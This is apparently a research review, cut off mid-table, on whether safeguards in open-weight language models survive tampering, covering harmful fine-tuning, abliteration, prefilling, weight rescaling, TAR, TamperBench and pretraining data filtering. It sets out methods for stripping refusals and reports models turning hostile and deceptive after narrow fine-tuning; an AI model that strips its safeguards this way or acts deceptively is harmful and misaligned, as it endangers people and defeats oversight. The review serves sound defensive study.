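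The two papers disagree about how much fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data weakens safety. Guo and colleagues found that it cut Llama 3.1 8B's safe answers on SORRY-Bench by more than half. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 1.36 out of 5 for the same model on the same test, which suggests that it mostly refused. Guo and colleagues retrained all the weights, which they had found did more damage than low-rank adaptation. The papers also used different versions of Alpaca and different judges. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so a claim that "benign fine-tuning breaks safety" is incomplete without the model, the training method and the test.

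Wang and colleagues cannot yet predict whether a given dataset contains a shortcut that would limit the damage, so a provider still has to test the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far beyond refusal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code, and the models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Gulati and Raval trained a small Gemma model on racist remarks about photographs of faces and then asked it about unrelated images. On a scale from 0 to 100, its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 39 when a tenth of the training data was harmful, and to 71 when all of it was. The paper gives the same score, 39.12, for a different run, so the 39 may be an error.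 Gulati and Raval also found that ten directions captured 60–70% of the variation in the model's activations during misaligned answers. They did not subtract the original model's activations, so some of that concentration may be common to all its answers.

### Would deeper safety training hold?

The four explanations lead to different expectations about better safety training.

| Explanation | What should make refusals last longer |
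|---|---|
| Shallow openings (Qi and colleagues) | Training the model to stop at any point in a harmful answer |
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Spreading refusal over many directions |
| Sparse weights (Wei and colleagues) | Making refusal depend on weights that ordinary tasks also need |
| Elasticity (Ji and colleagues) | Nothing added after pretraining, at least not for long |

Qi and colleagues tested their prediction by training the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave harmful output 42.1% of the time and the further-trained model 2.8%. After they fine-tuned both models on conversation summaries, the original gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time and the further-trained model 2.1%.

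Deepening the safety training made deliberate attacks harder but did not prevent them. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the deepened model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. An attack that hid harmful behaviour behind a secret phrase worked 80.0% of the time, down from 90.9%. Harmful examples contain whole answers, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce every token in them, so an attacker can also undo the protection on later tokens. In the product above, fine-tuning raises the chance of continuing as well as the chance of a compliant opening.

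*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that developers can extend safety training much deeper into a model's answers. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. The paper credits this with better resistance to answers that someone has already started for the model, which is an easier test than fine-tuning.

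Evidence on spreading refusal is also mixed. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied a technique that disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. They expected it to spread refusal across many directions in Llama 2 7B, but it concentrated refusal instead. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary chat model. After the researchers erased the refusal direction, the model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary chat model refused 20.4%. The margins of error overlap, so the technique may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't help. A similar technique that disturbs only the input layer left 38.1% of refusals in place. How a training method arranges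 refusal inside a model is evidently hard to predict from its design.

Elasticity is the most pessimistic of the four explanations, and its supporters can point to everything above that failed under determined fine-tuning. But some results fit it poorly. If fine-tuning simply returned a model to its pretrained state, its share of harmful responses should settle near the base model's, which was 68.6% for Llama 2. Llama 2's share instead levelled off at 15–25% with harmless data and reached 87.9% in six updates with harmful data. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so 68.6% may understate how willing they are to comply, but a return to pretraining would not easily explain both results. The models that Guo and colleagues trained, which apologise and then comply, were not reverting to pretrained habits either.

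The failures may also have a simpler explanation. A model that still has the knowledge and skill to write a harmful answer can learn to give it again from a few examples, however its safety training works internally. If so, deeper safety training could slow the relearning, but it would not become substantially harder unless the model lacked the knowledge.

The experiments so far cannot settle how much deepening the safety training slows its removal. Qi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. They could not repeat Meta's safety training from the beginning, so they added their examples to the finished model. They consider this inferior to building depth in from the start, so a developer who did that might get a better result than 55.2%.

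## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning (2022–2026)

Deeper safety training reduced the damage from a deliberate attack on Llama 2, but it did not include a simulated attack. Since 2022, other researchers have included one. They fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how much of the forbidden behaviour comes back, and adjust the original so that the next attack recovers less. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and later reduced the claim to hundreds.

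Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that open-weight models need such defences most, because their protection has to be in the weights before release.

### Self-destructing models and representation noising

Henderson and colleagues trained their self-destructing models with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In the outer loop, the defender changes the original so that the next copy will do worse at that task, while keeping the original good at the tasks it is meant for. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but Henderson and colleagues wanted one from which the harmful task is hard to learn.

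They measured the attacker's failure by the attacker's training loss, a penalty that falls as the copy gets better at the harmful task, and tried to raise that loss. They used a BERT-type model, which fills in missing words and does not write long answers.

When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same objective on a chat model, the loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps but stayed low at later ones, so the defence would stop only an attacker who gave up early. Raising a loss without limit can also make training unstable.

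In 2024 Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising. When a model reads harmful text, its activations hold information that later fine-tuning can build on. Representation noising adds a penalty that pushes those activations towards random noise, so that an attacker has less to start from. The title of the paper's first version included the words "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning", which the conference version replaced with "a defence mechanism against harmful finetuning".

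Tests by other teams support the more modest title. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model protected by representation noising, then tested it with jailbreak prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 model, though this comparison is rough because the models differ. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with and without representation noising. After fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests with the defense and 76.6% without it.

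### How TAR works

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues made some models refuse harmful requests and others perform poorly on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. They trained the second kind to produce fixed random activations for text on that subject while still predicting other text normally.

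The second stage simulates attacks. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on material an attacker might use, measuring at intervals how far the copy has recovered the forbidden ability. It then calculates what change to the weights would have reduced that recovery and applies the change to the original model, together with a correction that preserves ordinary ability. For the versions that restrict knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, for a total of 48,000 steps of simulated attack. They needed eight large GPUs for a model with 8 billion weights.

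They write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack from the training set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is large when the attack has worked, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the simulated attacks. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ grows when the model gets worse at ordinary text or its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful.

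An exact solution would have to trace how every original weight affects the result through all 64 updates, which takes too much computation with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computing the correction at the shifted weights, and applying it to the original weights.

They also changed how the defender measures failure. In place of the attacker's loss they use entropy, which measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

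$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log p(w)$$

Suppose only four next tokens are possible. A model that gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of about 0.17. A model that gives each of them 0.25 has the maximum entropy, about 1.39. TAR trains the original model so that an attacked copy stays near maximum entropy on dangerous text. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its run. For refusals, the researchers instead used a preference loss, which rewards an attacked copy for ranking a refusal above a harmful answer.

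### What TAR achieved

The main test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions cover specialist knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the corrected figures for Llama 3 8B that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR under the same title. General ability is the score on the unrelated parts of the MMLU exam. The strongest-attack row comes from their results for individual attacks.

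| | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, undefended → TAR | 67.3% → 54.7% | 68.2% → 56.5% | 68.2% → 60.7% |
| WMDP score, undefended | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP score, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP score, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| WMDP score, TAR after the strongest attack | 68% | 38% | 36% |
| WMDP score, best rival defence after attack (average) | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

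On average, TAR resisted attacks far better than the other defences, but the average makes the biosecurity result look better than it was. Of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, 18 left its score at 30% or below, while six brought it back above 50%. The strongest attack restored it to nearly the undefended model's score. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the strongest attack is a better measure of the safeguard than the average. TAR held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity, although the undefended model scored lower on those subjects, so attacks had less to recover.

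TAR lowered general ability by 10.6 points on average, so a developer using it would give up a good part of what makes the model worth releasing. Honest users can still train a TAR model on unrelated material. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a user's data happens to include some of the forbidden subject, the model may end up performing badly in general. This could happen to a hospital that fine-tunes on infectious disease notes.

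Refusals proved harder to protect than the removal of knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on the TAR model 63.9% of the time according to the paper's table, or 61.7% according to its text, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in their abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tried 28 attacks, which lasted 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases. In the 2025 conference abstract, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds", and the default attack in that version lasts 500 steps.

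The change followed an outside test. In December 2024 a team of ten that included Qi, Wei and Henderson published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. The order should not matter much, and an attacker can easily try several.

Tamirisa and colleagues looked for the cause and found a fault in a widely used software library. Fine-tuning shuffles its examples in an order set by a number called a seed, and the library had replaced the researchers' seeds with a default one. The final tests therefore used only data orders that had also been used to train the TAR defence. After fixing the fault, the researchers repeated one attack five times with different orders. None of the five runs made progress in the first 500 steps, but their results began to vary after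 that.

Qi's team also found that prompts alone could get around the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the ordinary conversation data they had used to preserve the models' general ability, which contained a lot of material on the dangerous subjects. After they cleaned the data and retrained the models, the weakness disappeared.

The published averages showed neither fault. The biosecurity score after attack was 31.3% in the first version and 35.2% in the second, and the scores for the other two subjects changed by less than a point, even though the default attack was half as long. The errors came to light because Tamirisa and colleagues had released their code and models and other people had attacked them. The abstract of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". The warning was partly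 aimed at policymakers, who were looking for ways to hold developers liable for what others do with their models.

According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues later reached a similar judgement about the whole field: developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best anyone has achieved against outside attackers is several hundred.

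If TAR holds for 500 steps, it multiplies the attacker's work at least 25 times compared with LLMU, a rival defence that gave way in under 20 steps when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it. An attack on a small model would still be cheap. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on such a model cost about $200, so 500 steps would cost about $10. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size. Without one, nobody can say what TAR would cost an attacker on a frontier model.

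### TamperBench

Developers had tested their defences against different attacks and with different measures, so nobody could compare the defences. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all in the same way. They applied nine kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data and manipulation of the model's activations, to 21 open-weight models. Most were ordinary releases from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging.

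They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when an answer is compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This condition matters because aggressive fine-tuning can destroy a model's general abilities while removing its refusals. Without the condition, the most damaging attack on Qwen3 8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

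Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a score above 0.74. Scores reached 0.86 to 0.90 on undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts, was usually the most effective method, but it averaged 0.84 against 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method.

TAR did best among the five defended models but was hardly a success. It lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to about 0.76, and it cut the model's MMLU-Pro score, before any attack, from about 0.45 to 0.18. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The runner-up, CRL, trains the model to separate harmful from harmless text in its activations. It kept the model's ability intact and reduced the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning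 (0.26 against 0.35), but it made almost no difference to deliberate attacks (0.87 against 0.88).

The inventors of the defences had released those five models themselves. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models themselves. With four of the defences, including CRL, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average for malicious attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it for the other two models. Two more defences left the Llama models barely able to answer exam questions, yet the attacked models still averaged 0.70 or more for harmfulness.

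A smaller follow-up found that larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. One kind of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model. This fits the claim by Ji and colleagues that larger models lose their safety training more readily, but two pairs of models are weak evidence, and a second attack showed almost no difference between the two Qwen models.

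### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

TAR and similar methods are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the refusal direction out of the weights, and prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue.

They tried both against TAR and against SEAM, a 2025 method that revives Henderson's idea of a model that destroys itself. SEAM compares two gradients, the directions in which the weights would move during training on harmful text and on harmless text. Its self-destructive loss is their similarity:

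$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. Lowering it makes each training step towards harmful answers also a step away from good ordinary answers, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers ruins it. Abliteration does not train on harmful answers, so it does not trigger this damage.

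The table gives the share of requests that drew harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Test and defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no added defence | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, no added defence | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
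| HarmBench, no added defence | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise this as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a TAR model with 1 billion weights. TAR is an exception to the starting figure, as it gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. Abliteration caused nearly all of the rise, since prefilling alone added little to models of this size.

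These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful reply. This favors the attacker, but someone who holds the weights can try every variant, and ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full rate on average. The results for TAR are less certain than the table suggests. Another table in the paper, for what should be the same search, lists TAR's HarmBench rate as 77% instead of 33%. In a later experiment on the same base model, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests, up from 26%. TAR seems to resist abliteration better than SEAM does, but the margin is uncertain.

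*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, makes the same criticism of the field. It argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows TAR's structure but simulates abliteration. At each training step, the program tries edits that remove refusal from a copy of the model, picks the most damaging one, and adjusts the original so that harmful answers become less likely even after such an edit. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% by itself, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also raised the share of harmless instructions the model refused from 0% to 11%.

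On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. TAR worked better against fine-tuning, lowering its success rate to 50.4%, but lowered abliteration's only to 83%. Using both brought fine-tuning down to 43.0% and abliteration to 67.0%, which was the best combination in the study but still far above the rates for an unattacked model. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence will stay exploitable as long as it makes refusal harder to remove but leaves the harmful knowledge in place. Training a finished model to lose knowledge seems to have a similar weakness. An attack restored the TAR biosecurity model's score to 68% in 500 steps, so it was probably recovering what the model already knew.

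### Why defenders report better results than outsiders

The defence works best against the attacks it was trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues found this during development, when one type of attack broke an early version of TAR. They added a short form of that attack to the simulated attacks used in training, and the WMDP score after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. It is also evidence that the defence had little effect on an attack until they trained against it, and developers cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

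Hossain and colleagues measured the same dependence directly. They tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On Qwen3 8B, the tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored 0.82 or higher. Some of these methods were designed for a provider whose customers slip a few harmful examples into their data, and they may work well for that purpose. They do not stop someone who holds the weights and can train on harmful examples alone.

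Attack settings also matter, because an attack that fails with one set may succeed with another, and a defender has little reason to keep looking after the first failure. TamperBench's 40 attempts per pairing are closer to what a motivated attacker would do. Like stopping early, averaging over attacks makes a defense look stronger than it is, because it mixes failed attempts with the one an attacker would keep.

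The choice of metric can even reverse a ranking. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, track a model throughout an attack instead of testing it only before and after. Every 100 steps they multiply its safety (the share of WMDP biosecurity questions it gets wrong) by its general ability, and they add up the results over the run of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot \text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

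Their published scores lie between 0 and 1 and are effectively averages over the run. A model with a safety of 0.75 and an ability of 0.60 throughout would score 0.45. If its ability were 0.15 instead, it would score 0.11.

By this measure TAR came last of eleven models, scoring 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence, came first with 0.358. TAR had a high safety score over the run, 0.917, but an ability score of only 0.144. Guessing on WMDP would give a safety score of about 0.75, so 0.917 suggests that the TAR model often gave no usable answer.

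Tamirisa and colleagues would dispute this way of scoring. They argue that a defender need not preserve the model's ability after an attack, since that is the attacker's problem. They are right about malicious attackers, and Henderson and colleagues set out to build a model that becomes useless under harmful fine-tuning. But the argument doesn't cover the ability that TAR removes before any attack, or the effect on honest users whose data overlaps with the forbidden subject. Dahlgren and Muhamed's score combines all of these losses, so a low score can mean either that a defence worked as planned or that it broke the model. Their ranking is also coarse, because they used only 100 questions per exam, and the defended models came from Llama 3 while the undefended one came from Llama 3.1.

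### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with attacks that the defence was not trained against, preferably chosen by someone other than the defence's inventor. The testers should tune the attack settings for each model separately, repeat each attack with several random seeds, and report the strongest result alongside the average. They should include attacks that need no training, since an attacker would probably try those first. Before the attack, they should compare the defended model's ability with the undefended model's to see how much honest users lose. Afterwards, they should measure ability again and discard results from any attack that leaves the model too damaged to be useful.

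The attacker's budget should be reported in money and computing time as well as training steps, because 500 steps are a much smaller obstacle on a model with 8 billion weights than on one a hundred times larger. TamperBench meets most of these conditions, but Hossain and colleagues tested mainly models of up to 8 billion weights, and only defences that try to preserve refusals, not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

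## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining (2025–2026)

Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so a good enough attack can bring it back. With pretraining data filtering, developers remove the dangerous texts before training starts so that the model never learns the material. Ten examples can undo refusal training, but an attacker facing a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes a body of suitable text and enough computing to train on it.

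In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights, several times larger than those in earlier open studies. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, used the biosecurity part of the WMDP exam to measure the models' knowledge of biology that overlaps with weapons work.

### How the filter worked

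The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a Llama model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the sensitive subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data, and this stage takes almost no computing. A small classifier then reads the rest and separates documents about the sensitive subjects from ordinary ones that only mention, for example, a pathogen. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Running it took about 0.83% as much computing as training the language model, and the whole filtering run lasted a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

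O'Brien and colleagues relied mostly on the first stage of filtering, the blocklist. For the main 500 billion tokens of pretraining, they dropped every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting sensitive text through. Their two filtered models differed only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which contained extra instructional and specialist text. In that phase, they again dropped everything the blocklist caught (9.36%) for the strongly filtered model. For the other, they kept documents that the classifier marked as harmless and dropped 4.96%. They compared both with an unfiltered model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text.

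### What the filtered models withstood

A multiple-choice exam can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

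The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text, lowered the score further. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance outside biology, on tests of the other MMLU subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

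The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents they had used to build the blocklist. They ran four attacks, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA, each for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best later-stage defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A hospital or school that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

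Manipulating the filtered models' internal activations worked better than other attacks. It raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but failed on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

The experiment's design also has limits. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full biosecurity exam, because the researchers stopped training once it reached that level, so there was little knowledge to remove. None of the models had been instruction-tuned to work as a chatbot. The blocklist, the attack data and the exam all come from the WMDP project. This probably makes the filter look better matched to its target than it would be if a developer built it without knowing the exam in advance, and it gives the attacker ideal study material.

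O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the models' ignorance by adding false biology text to the last phase of training. The models then learned the real material slightly more slowly, but the false text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised their exam scores. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Answering from a text in the prompt

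The most serious limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well.

Adding circuit breaking stopped them, because it disrupts how a model processes the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

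O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for simple facts, but less so when the person cannot follow a paper they find and needs it explained, which language models do well.

The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and connect that database only for customers it trusts. But anyone who downloads an open model can connect any documents they like.

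### Technical knowledge and dispositions

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict Deep Ignorance. Casper and colleagues read the company's results as showing that its implementation of filtering was ineffective. They add that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that other large companies also gave no precise details of what they had filtered or how they had checked the result.

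The two experiments also tested different things. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser, which supplies the kind of information that a filter removes. Their simulated attacker also had specialist data and a far larger budget. Under those conditions, even a filter that worked as well as the one in Deep Ignorance might have made little difference. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence that filtering does not stop a well-equipped attacker, but weak evidence about whether the filter kept the knowledge out of the model.

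The effect of filtering also depends on the type of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models pretrained with the toxic text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked Maini's models by fine-tuning, filtering gave no consistent protection.

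Their explanation is that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove its source. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request need no precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from almost anywhere in its training data. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field seems to build a durable safeguard, but filtering for simple dispositions such as refusal, or for narrow scientific topics, does not. They leave open what happens when harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as attack and defence do in computer security.

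Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and found that refusal training on medical questions worked better on their filtered models than on an unfiltered one. Filtering out knowledge of a subject therefore need not make a model worse at recognising requests it should refuse, and developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

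Rathi and Radford also switched from filtering whole documents to filtering individual tokens, since a harmless document may contain a few revealing sentences. They used a classifier to mark tokens, then either hid the marked tokens from the model or stopped it from learning to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's biology ability less than removing documents did.

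Filtering had more effect in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These figures describe a model's lack of medical knowledge at release. They do not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to teach it medicine.

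### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filters miss some text, and a model can work out part of a forbidden subject from permitted material. In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence against this. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of the tokens, from a pretraining dataset. Then, once every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the extra step is

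$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_F)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction error on the medical documents $\mathcal{D}_F$, $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary training step, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus, because it reduces the error.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the count in millions. RMU is an unlearning method they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

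| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion weights, DETER required over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU's stayed small. General ability hardly changed, though the largest model did somewhat worse in biology than with filtering alone.

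Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of that model's pretraining data, and every model caught up within the attack budget. Glarou and Jaggi lowered the suppression strength for the largest model, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others. On medical exam questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack on the two largest models.

In this study, 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning were enough to undo document filtering, yet the filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted 305 million. The most likely reason is that the two teams used different tests of recovery. Predicting medical prose as well as another model depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model picks up quickly, while the WMDP exam requires particular facts. Reports of how many tokens filtering withstands therefore need to include what the attacker was trying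 to recover.

### The same model written with different numbers

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the result of Deep Ignorance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that how quickly a model learns during fine-tuning depends on the particular way its weights express its behaviour, as well as on what it knows. Rosati had earlier proposed representation noising, a defence that later tests undermined.

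Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. Language models contain pairs of matrices, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. If the query weight $q$ is 6 and the key weight $k$ is 4, their product is 24. Multiplying $q$ by 10 and dividing $k$ by 10 gives 60 and 0.4, whose product is still 24, so the model's answers stay the same.

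Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, however, and not the product. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the product $p = qk$ by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta\,(q^2 + k^2)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}$$

The term in brackets is 52 for the first pair and about 3,600 for the second. The same step therefore moves the second model about 69 times as far, although the two models behaved identically before training. The effect is less simple in a real model, which has many such pairs and where larger steps can overshoot. Still, someone who holds the weights can rescale them with very little computation.

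Rosati and colleagues rescaled the published Deep Ignorance models and fine-tuned them for 293 updates on WMDP biosecurity questions, holding out 100 questions for testing. The figures are averages over three runs, except in the first column, which gives the median.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
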